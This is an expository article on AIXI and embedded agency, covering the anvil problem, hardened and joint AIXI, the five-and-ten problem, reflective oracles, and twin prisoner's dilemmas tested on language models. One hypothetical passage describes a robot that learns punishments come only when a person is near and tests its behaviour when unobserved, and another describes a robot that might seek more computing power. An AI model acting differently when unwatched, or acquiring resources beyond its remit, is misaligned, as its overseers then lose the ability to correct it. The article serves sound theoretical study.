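AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a standard for measuring practical AI systems. In AIXI, the agent and its world affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. This excludes Newcomb's predictor, which learns something about the participant other than through the participant's actions, and a falling anvil, which affects an agent other than through its observations. No computer can run AIXI, but it formalizes the assumption of separation more exactly than any other model. Theorists of embedded agency therefore often start by asking what they would have to change in AIXI to put the agent inside its world.

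### How AIXI chooses

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds the model in stages. In cycle t the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, made up of an observation and a reward r_t. An agent that knew the probability of every percept could find the best policy by calculating each option's expected total reward. This is the same calculation as in the equation for V, except that the whole history replaces the state.

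AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment ν, the weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves it. AIXI's forecast is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t),

where the sum runs over all the environments ν. The double bar means that the actions to its right are given. They come from outside, and ν supplies only the probability of the percepts that follow.

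Experience then changes the weights. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 12, so the first starts with four times the weight of the second. If the first gave the next percept a probability of 1/16 and the second gave it a probability of 1, the second ends up with four times the weight of the first.

Finally, AIXI takes the action a_t that reaches the maximum in

max over a_t, Σ over e_t, … max over a_m, Σ over e_m of (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_t…e_m, given the history and a_t…a_m),

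where m is the last cycle of its life. The formula alternates between AIXI's best action and an average over what the environment might do in response. AIXI takes it for granted that it will choose the best action at every later step too.

No other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter shows that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, using an example with two possible worlds. In one, choosing 1 as the first action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and choosing 0 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess, however intelligent it is. AIXI also cannot be computed. Hutter's computable version competes only with agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps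 per cycle, and it takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle itself. For 100-bit programs, that is about 10³⁰ times t.

### The missing machine

The double bar introduces separation, because every hypothesis describes how percepts depend on actions but not the machine that computes the actions. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes but compute on private tapes that the other cannot read. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating the player. They add that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, so the model also assumes constancy.

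The list contains only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so no world containing AIXI is on the list. Adding more computable environments would not change this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI therefore cannot consider itself or another AIXI as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that when two AIXI agents meet, neither ever considers its true environment.

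Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, say that a model that separates the agent from its environment is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, and that this explains why the model is so common. They think it fails for a machine that must check, repair or upgrade itself, such as a distant space probe.

### The anvil problem

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of the model, discusses what a robot running a good approximation of AIXI would expect to happen if it dropped an anvil on its own computer. The robot has never been destroyed, and so far each percept has led to another, so the simplest programs that fit this history go on producing percepts after the anvil lands. The robot might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or even to see it more clearly once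 the camera lens is out of the way. If some of its hypotheses predict a large reward, it may drop the anvil to test them.

AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, since some programs in the mixture stop producing output, and theorists usually count the missing rewards as zero. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys the machine choosing its actions, so it has no good reason to expect its percepts to end when the anvil hits. A program that ends them then needs an extra rule that nothing in the robot's past supports, and the added length lowers the program's weight. People expect to die, though they never have before, because they have seen others die and think of themselves as similar. AIXI could model all those other brains perfectly but could not represent itself as one of them.

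The defender in the dialogue suggests training the robot with punishments as it lifts the anvil. The critic has three replies. The robot would learn what its programmers think is dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. A series of small punishments would not deter a robot that suspects a huge reward is at the bottom of a cliff. The robot would also notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button, and might test what happens when nobody is there.

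Hutter has long held that AIXI would not drop the anvil. Many people have believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, and most of them stayed out of danger. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case that seems harder for AIXI, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so the robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

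Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that can learn from such episodes, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI". It differs from the original only "off-policy", meaning after histories that contain actions its policy would not have chosen. Suppose engineers apply a harmless voltage to the robot's circuits, and its arm moves right when the robot would have moved it left. Ordinary AIXI finds "right" in its record of actions and carries on, because it doesn't treat the actions themselves as evidence about how the world works. Hardened AIXI ignores the record. At every step it recalculates, from its percepts alone, which actions it would have chosen, and treats those as its past actions. It therefore takes its action to have been "left" while its camera shows the arm going right, and it can explain the mismatch only by something in the world. This leads it to give more weight to hypotheses on which voltage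 garbles its actions. Simple versions of these hypotheses also imply that an anvil would garble its actions permanently, so the robot has a reason not to drop it.

Part of this argument has been proved. If a computable process interferes with its actions, hardened AIXI earns as much reward on average as ordinary AIXI would in a game whose rules included the same interference. The step from harmless voltages to anvils is informal, and it requires engineers to tamper with the robot safely before they let it near heavy objects.

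Critics objected that people avoid injury largely because it hurts, and that people who cannot feel pain often maim or kill themselves by accident. The historical believers in a separate soul may therefore have survived because they felt pain, regardless of that belief. Wyeth accepts that engineers might have to add something like pain by lowering the robot's rewards when its body is at risk. Wyeth also sees a possible problem with hardware upgrades. A real robot would only approximate AIXI, and after an upgrade it might attribute its earlier, worse choices to interference. It might then seek more computing power to prevent further interference, but Wyeth could not prove whether it would.

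Some alleged failures of AIXI have less to do with separation. The researcher Nate Soares imagined a box of prizes that destroys itself if its thermometer detects heat from a nearby agent thinking too hard. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI with some experience of such boxes would learn to predict the heat, as it would any other regularity. The radiation is different because it changes the agent's choices themselves.

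### Alexei and Emmy

Hardened AIXI is still like a player outside a game, and learns about its hardware only through faults in the controller. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask for a theory of an agent that is inside its world. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is "playing real life". AIXI is a good model of Alexei, and they list four ways Emmy differs.

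| Alexei | Emmy | What becomes difficult for Emmy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only through a controller and observes only a screen | Has no clear line across which inputs and outputs pass | Saying what depends on her choice, especially if the world contains copies of her |
| Can hold every possible game in his head | Is smaller than the world she has to model | Bayesian learning, which starts with complete hypotheses and rules them out |
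| Has no need to think about himself | Can reason about herself and improve herself | Making sure that a change helps and leaves her goals intact |
| Can treat himself as an indivisible atom | Is made of the same kind of parts as everything else | Keeping her parts from working against each other |

The first difference means that separation fails. The third threatens constancy, and the fourth threatens unity, since a part that Emmy sets up to earn money might pursue it at the expense of her other aims. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the differences are connected. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts. Her world is much larger than she is, so it has room for copies of her, which make it harder to distinguish her outputs from everyone else's.

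### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that knows it is part of the world, and knows how it works, also has a problem. In their example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, so it can work out what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero, and calculating what it can expect given that it takes the $5 means dividing by zero.

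Agents that reason by logical proof have a worse problem. Suppose the agent spends a long time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. If it finds none, it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the $10 bill really is worth more. Now consider the sentence S:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

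In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent, searching for long enough, finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first part of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second part is true as well.
4. Hence, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this too.
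5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system of this kind that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but S is true only because the agent never takes the $10 bill, so S doesn't show that the bill is worthless. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conclusion a spurious counterfactual. More thought doesn't correct it, and neither does experience, because the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

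AIXI does not have this problem. Its actions enter its model of the world from outside, so it can try each one in the formula without contradicting anything it knows. No physical agent is separate from its world in this way, but assuming separation gives a clear meaning to "what would happen if I did this instead". A theory of embedded agents has to find another way to define that question.

The obvious replacements do not quite work. The agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. It would then usually take the $10, since it is easy to prove that taking the bill yields $10. But in a world that works the same way and is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can be shorter. Alternatively, the agent could remain slightly unsure of what it will do. Everitt and colleagues require this in their model of embedded agents, where every action must have a nonzero probability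 so that the agent can condition on it. This avoids the division by zero, but the agent may still imagine unreasonable consequences. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left and thinks that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could make it go right. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it pictures itself doing so with damaged circuits.

A more promising idea is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at random, and see what happens. It can then learn what the $10 bill is worth, if it faces similar choices often enough and survives the experiments.

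### Predicting actions and percepts together

The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to remove the double bar. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which tries to predict its actions and percepts as one sequence, with the same mixture of programs. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

With this change, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predict both what it does and what it sees. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures online may be a way of putting off work and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

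Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple world. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next percept. It gives the correct percept too little probability so often that the probability it gives to the whole true series of percepts shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for that series never drops below a fixed positive number, because the copying world is one of its hypotheses and predicts every percept correctly.

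Normalising the mixture's probabilities removes this failure. The probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs in the mixture stop producing output. Normalising divides each one by their total, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any computable, deterministic world, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

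The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because the process by which joint AIXI chooses actions is not among its own hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about what it will do. No computer program could generate the harmful sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose one. So it is unknown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable worlds.

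The positive result is also limited to percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always takes the $5 bill could learn to predict its payoff perfectly and still be wrong about what it would get by taking the $10.

### Oracles and the grain of truth

Joint AIXI has trouble predicting itself because it is more powerful than any of the programs it considers. In game theory, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described the general form of this problem in 1993. A Bayesian learner can count on learning to predict something only if its initial beliefs give it some probability. A set of possible policies and worlds contains a "grain of truth" if it includes the best policy for an agent with beliefs over the set. AIXI's set does not contain one, because the best policy for an agent that believes the world is computable is not computable.

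Adding more powerful programs leads to a paradox. If programs A and B each simulate the other to predict it, neither finishes. And if some procedure could predict every program, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, describes a hypothetical device that avoids the paradox by sometimes answering at random. Programs can query the device about whether a given program, which may itself use the device, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The device returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the device may choose at random, and yes and no need not be equally likely.

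Suppose the contrary program queries the device about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device returned yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the correct answer would always be no. If it returned yes less than half the time, the correct answer would always be yes. The device must therefore return yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case where the device may answer at random.

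An agent with access to such a device can belong to its own set of hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, proves that one of these oracles is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nothing signals when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, constructs a set that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents with any reasonable beliefs over the set.

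Wyeth and Hutter regard a version of AIXI with such an oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness. This version no longer has to treat its own actions as if an adversary had picked them, and it is in one respect easier to approximate than the original. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it still has unlimited computing power. It is part of its world, like Emmy, but its mind is as large as Alexei's, and nobody knows how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

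There are also many reflective oracles, which can give different answers, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all use the same oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings. Such an agent should still learn even if the real world contains no oracle.

### Agents that predict themselves

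Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and a second about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Self-AIXI is only partly embedded. Wyeth and Hutter observe that it assumes the process behind its actions is independent of the environment. Wyeth adds that its inventors had a different purpose, to model how learning systems turn the results of a slow search into a quick habit. With a reflective oracle, however, the independence assumption matters surprisingly little, because the agent also gives some weight to worlds in which that process and the environment are connected.

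Wyeth combines the reflective oracle, the joint sequence of actions and percepts, and the one-step choice into an agent called self-reflective AIXI. This agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them, so it can learn something about them that a planning agent can't. After some experience of radiation, it can predict that its actions in the contaminated room will be bad and stay out, without any special recalculation of its past.

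The same doubt about its later actions can also stop the agent from taking a good action. In the "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. An agent that plans every step jumps in and swims, but one that predicts its own actions might not be sure that it would swim, so it stays on the shore. As in the five-and-ten problem, it never corrects its mistaken belief about an action because it avoids that action. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since an agent built to trust its plans wouldn't learn about the radiation.

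This gap affected Catt and colleagues' attempt to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their proof requires Self-AIXI's hypotheses to include its own policy. They gave no example where this holds, but reflective oracles provide one. The proof also requires a technical condition that, in Wyeth's view, comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the island example, the condition amounts to knowing that one would swim before ever having tried. Wyeth published an alternative theorem that an agent does almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the same way. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take.

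Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the need for the technical condition by adding random exploration. On each step, their version of Self-AIXI has a small probability τ of picking its action at random. It will sometimes jump into the water by chance, discover that it can swim, and correct its estimates. Kim and Lee prove that its expected reward from any sufficiently late point onwards is within a small margin ε of the best possible, provided that its hypotheses contain a grain of truth.

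Another agent, AIQI, has the same guarantee but no model of the environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. AIQI has an explicit limit on its exploration rate τ, which can be at most ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is at most one random action in 2,000. The reward that follows an action depends on what AIQI does next, so AIQI needs a grain of truth about itself even though it doesn't model the environment. It is also weaker than AIXI off-policy. If it learns from another agent's history, it may choose the actions that would be best for that agent, which need not be the best for AIQI.

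The guarantee gives an agent little protection against dropping an anvil on itself, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. If the agent has already chosen hell or crushed its own hardware, the best policy from there earns nothing either, so the agent matches it. A robot that regularly carries an anvil over its head and acts at random once in 2,000 steps will eventually drop the anvil, and will still count as nearly optimal afterwards.

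### The agent as part of the computation

In all these repairs, a device outside the world still computes the agent's choices. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removed that device in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent stores its program and memory in the environment, which can read and rewrite them. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. An outside machine still runs the program, with unlimited speed. For a "space-time-embedded" agent, the environment also runs the program, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

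The value of such an agent, given its states π₁ to π_{t−1} so far, is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) [ γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t) ],

where the sum runs over possible next states π_t. Here ρ is the best available model of the world, u measures how good the result is, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no actions and no maximum. The only choice left is that of the first program, π₁, which can have at most l bits. The people who write the program make that choice, much as a designer picked the policy for the absent-minded driver.

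Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its heart, and u is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid may strike and destroy it. The best first program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, perhaps because it learns to avoid these patterns. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment can soon blur or vanish. From then on, π_t is just whichever part of the world u is measuring.

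This model can describe an anvil without special treatment, because the agent is as breakable as everything else in the environment. But it gives up AIXI's claim to be a good agent in every world. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's program, every agent has a world that detects its program, gives it no reward, and rewards every other agent at every step. The formula also gives no method for finding a good first program. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the formula seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

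## A prisoner's dilemma between copies

An agent that is part of its world may meet a copy of itself. For example, two companies might send instances of the same language model to negotiate with each other. The standard agent model treats the copy as part of the environment, like everything else outside the agent's decision procedure. But the copy runs that same procedure, so the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

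### Independent players and twins

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the other player's are symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, and the agent knows this. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this game is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin in the predictor's role.

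Suppose the agent treats the twin as an independent part of the environment that cooperates with some fixed probability q. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. The twin does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both cooperating.

Now suppose instead that the twin makes the same move as the agent with probability s. The evidential values are

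Cooperate: 3s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

Defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperation has the higher value when 3s is more than 5 − 4s, or when s exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). For twins who follow the same deterministic program with the same inputs, s is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. But s can be lower even when twins run the same program. If the program tosses a fair coin and each twin has its own coin, they match only half the time.

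Choosing a policy in advance was enough when both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, but here an agent that does so still defects if it imagines changing only its own copy of the decision rule and not its twin's. An agent using functional decision theory cooperates because it treats a change to the rule as a change to every copy.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues instead take the value of s from the agent's own beliefs. AIXI's hypotheses describe environments, but those of what they call an embedded Bayesian agent describe universes, each of which specifies how the agent itself behaves as well as how everything else responds.

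The agent averages its universes, weighted by their probability, into a mixture ρ. After a history h, the mixture gives two forecasts: ρ(a | h), the probability that the agent will take action a, and ρ(e | h, a), the probability of percept e if it does. The first forecast is self-prediction. After each action or percept, the agent gives more weight to the universes that predicted it. Self-AIXI, by contrast, keeps its beliefs about its own actions separate from its beliefs about percepts, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

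The embedded agent chooses by updating its beliefs as if it had taken each action in turn and comparing the expected rewards. This is evidential decision theory. It requires every action to have a nonzero probability, for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem.

In a simple example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player is a copy of itself and a 50% chance that the other player is unrelated and equally likely to make either move. The agent has not decided yet and thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The middle column below shows the probabilities it therefore gives to the four possible universes. The right-hand column shows an agent that gives each move the same overall probability but treats the two players as unconnected.

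| Universe | Linked beliefs | Separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Both defect | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 1/8 | 1/4 |

When the agent with linked beliefs considers cooperating, it sets aside the two universes in which it defects. The other player cooperates in three quarters of what remains, so s is 3/4, just above 5/7. Cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 2. For the agent with separate beliefs, the other player cooperates half the time whichever move it considers, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

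Meulemans and colleagues call the connection between the agent and other parts of its universe functional similarity, and they measure it as shared information. If w is the agent's prior probability, the similarity of a policy π and an environment ν is

S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

In the example, S is log₂(3/8 ÷ 1/4), or about 0.58 bits, for each universe where the players match, and −1 bit for each universe where they differ. The weighted average is about 0.19 bits, which is how much the agent would learn on average about the other player by learning its own policy. With separate beliefs, S is always zero, and the agent behaves exactly like one that stands outside its world.

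Agents are often functionally similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model or the same genes, or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. An agent that allows for this can use its self-model to predict how others will act in situations it has never seen. Averaged over universes according to the agent's own prior, linked beliefs predict at least as well as the matching separate beliefs. They can predict worse in a particular universe, because an agent that expects similarity may take longer to learn that the other player is different.

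### Equilibria between similar agents

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that the players are separate, so that one can change policy while the others' behaviour stays fixed.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how other players' choices correlate with its own. Those beliefs must match what actually happens. Mutual cooperation qualifies if each twin believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. Both cooperate, so nothing either twin sees contradicts this belief.

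Such a player is certain to cooperate, so its beliefs conditional on defecting are undefined. The solution is to start with beliefs that assign a small probability ε to both players defecting and the remaining 1 − ε to both cooperating. As ε shrinks towards zero, one player's defection still implies the other's.

The subjective version lets players hold any belief about moves they never make. An embedded equilibrium is stricter because all players must judge such moves by the same publicly known distribution over possible universes, which reflects how the agents are actually related. For example, if a designer has given both players the same program, the distribution might include only universes where their policies are identical. Mutual cooperation between twins is also an embedded equilibrium.

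The main theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the payoffs are known and every player sees every move. In these games, embedded agents that plan optimally eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem requires the grain-of-truth condition to hold for the universe that all the agents' choices together produce. If the agents also share the same mixture of hypotheses, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues construct sets of hypotheses that meet the grain-of-truth condition using reflective oracles and a related device of their own.

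The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection can be an equilibrium of either kind. Its implications are even weaker when agents have to learn the payoffs from experience. Any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because agents never test their beliefs about actions they avoid.

### How two copies learn to cooperate

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two copies of an agent that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are copies. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent cares only about the current round, so neither can gain from building trust or threatening to retaliate.

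Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other player's policy comes at random from a long list. The two programs are in fact identical and deterministic, so they always make the same move. Suppose they begin by defecting, and let m_k be the probability that a policy from the list would defect in each of the first k rounds against a defector. The copy hypothesis predicted the other player's moves with certainty, and the alternative predicted them with probability m_k. After k rounds, the odds that the other is a copy are therefore

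α : (1 − α) × m_k.

With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice once the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is 1/4, this happens when m_k falls below 1/3. The agents defect until then and cooperate from then on. Cooperation becomes worthwhile because they have learned from a run of mutual defections that they think alike.

The outcome depends on the prior. If α is more than 1/2, the agents cooperate from the first round. But if policies that always defect against a defector make up a tenth of the list by weight, m_k never falls below 0.1, and the agents defect forever when α is 1/11 or less.

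Other research produces cooperation in repeated games through a different mechanism. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses "learning-aware" agents, which account for how their own moves influence what the other players learn. This influence is causal, so a player can benefit from it without evidential reasoning.

An agent that stands outside its world can also learn to cooperate with its copy if one of its hypotheses is an environment that repeats the agent's move. It then behaves just like the embedded agent, but it falsely believes that its own move causes the other player's, and someone had to add that odd environment to its hypotheses. The fixed-procedure model can therefore give the right prediction in this case, but only with the wrong explanation.

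### Why simplicity favours similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high α is reasonable for an agent that prefers simple hypotheses, as AIXI does. If each agent's program is 100 bits long, describing a universe with two unrelated programs takes about 200 bits, while describing a universe that runs the same program twice takes little more than 100. They prove that under this type of simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

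The proof shows that the link exists, but not that it is strong enough for cooperation. A universe with two copies is vastly more probable than one with any particular pair of different agents, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰ different programs of that length for the second agent, and their combined probability largely cancels this advantage. The weight left to copies depends on the programming language. Copies get about half the weight if a single bit chooses between "the same program again" and "a new program", but only about a thousandth if the first option takes ten bits more than the second. The choice of language usually matters little for AIXI because experience eventually outweighs it, but here it can determine whether the agents ever begin to cooperate.

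### Nine language models and a similarity score

Language models are natural candidates for such reasoning because they learn to predict text that includes both their own actions and what happens next. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model still defects when it learns how similar the other player is to it.

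They used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told each of nine models to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent was seeing the same information and that its decision-making was a given percentage similar to the model's own. They varied this percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never cooperated at 90% or 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose almost at random throughout, and its cooperation rose only slowly with the score.

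The models' written reasoning explains some of these differences. GPT 5.4 mini treated the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%. It reasoned that defecting was better against either move and that a player who thought the same way would defect too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument in one answer at 100%. In another answer, at 80%, it compared expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and chose to cooperate.

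Those figures assume that a player who does not match will do the opposite. With these payoffs, cooperation is then better only above 75%. Most models that calculated expected payoffs instead assumed that the rest of the time the other player would defect, whatever the model did. Qwen 3.5 27B, given a score of 40%, calculated an expected payoff of 0.8 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting, and put the threshold at 50%. Two models can therefore both reason evidentially and disagree about what to do at 60%, because "60% similar" does not specify what happens in the other 40% of cases. An earlier prompt told the model only that it was some percentage similar to its opponent. That wording had at least three incompatible readings, and Kundu and colleagues revised it several times.

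The written reasoning suggests that nearly all the cooperation was selfish. Another language model sorted the reasons into categories. In its classification, maximising one's own payoff was important in every scenario, while the players' combined welfare hardly came up. Arguments from the symmetry between the players became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

### Similarity equilibrium

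Kundu and colleagues turn the most common line of reasoning into a definition. Suppose all players follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching. The players are in a similarity equilibrium with similarity b if switching would not raise that player's expected payoff, given that each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy.

If b is 0, nobody else switches, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium in which all players have the same strategy. If b is 1, everyone switches together, so the players must already be using the best strategy they could share. For the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects

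b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is less than 2 if b is more than 1/2. A player who leaves mutual defection expects 2b, which is more than 1 under the same condition. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one below it.

This threshold is not comparable with the 5/7 calculated earlier, because the payoffs and the meaning of the probability are both different. A player who stays put may still make the same move, so b is not the probability of a match.

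The definition predicts some of the models' behaviour well. Raising the rewards to 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting against a cooperator lowers the predicted threshold to 20%, and raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply near 50% when it reasoned for longer. The definition does not predict GPT 5.4 mini's constant defection or the fall in Claude Haiku's cooperation at high scores. Some games also have no similarity equilibrium at certain values of b, whereas every symmetric game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

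### Do the models have a decision theory?

If a model had one fixed way of deciding, its choices should not depend on how the prompt describes the same facts. Kundu and colleagues retested five of the models with the similarity scores restated as differences, so that "80% similar" became "20% different". They also tested a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone.

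| Model | Rising similarity score | Stated as difference | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Defection to full cooperation | Largely unchanged | High cooperation from 60% similarity |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Defection to full cooperation | Slightly less cooperation | At most 42% cooperation |
| Gemma 4 31B | Defection to full cooperation | Cooperates only at 0% different | Cooperates only at 100% similarity, and at most 42% of the time |
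| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70%, then falls to zero | Always defects | Never cooperates |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects | Largely unchanged | No high cooperation at any score |

The fixed-procedure model works fairly well for Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini. A single rule for each, roughly evidential for Gemini and causal for GPT 5.4 mini, describes most of their behavior in these tests. The model works badly for Claude Haiku. Someone who saw only the first column might think Haiku uses evidential reasoning that breaks down at high scores, while someone who saw only the second might think it reasons causally. A longer rule that mentions the wording would fit both columns, but only because someone wrote it after seeing the results.

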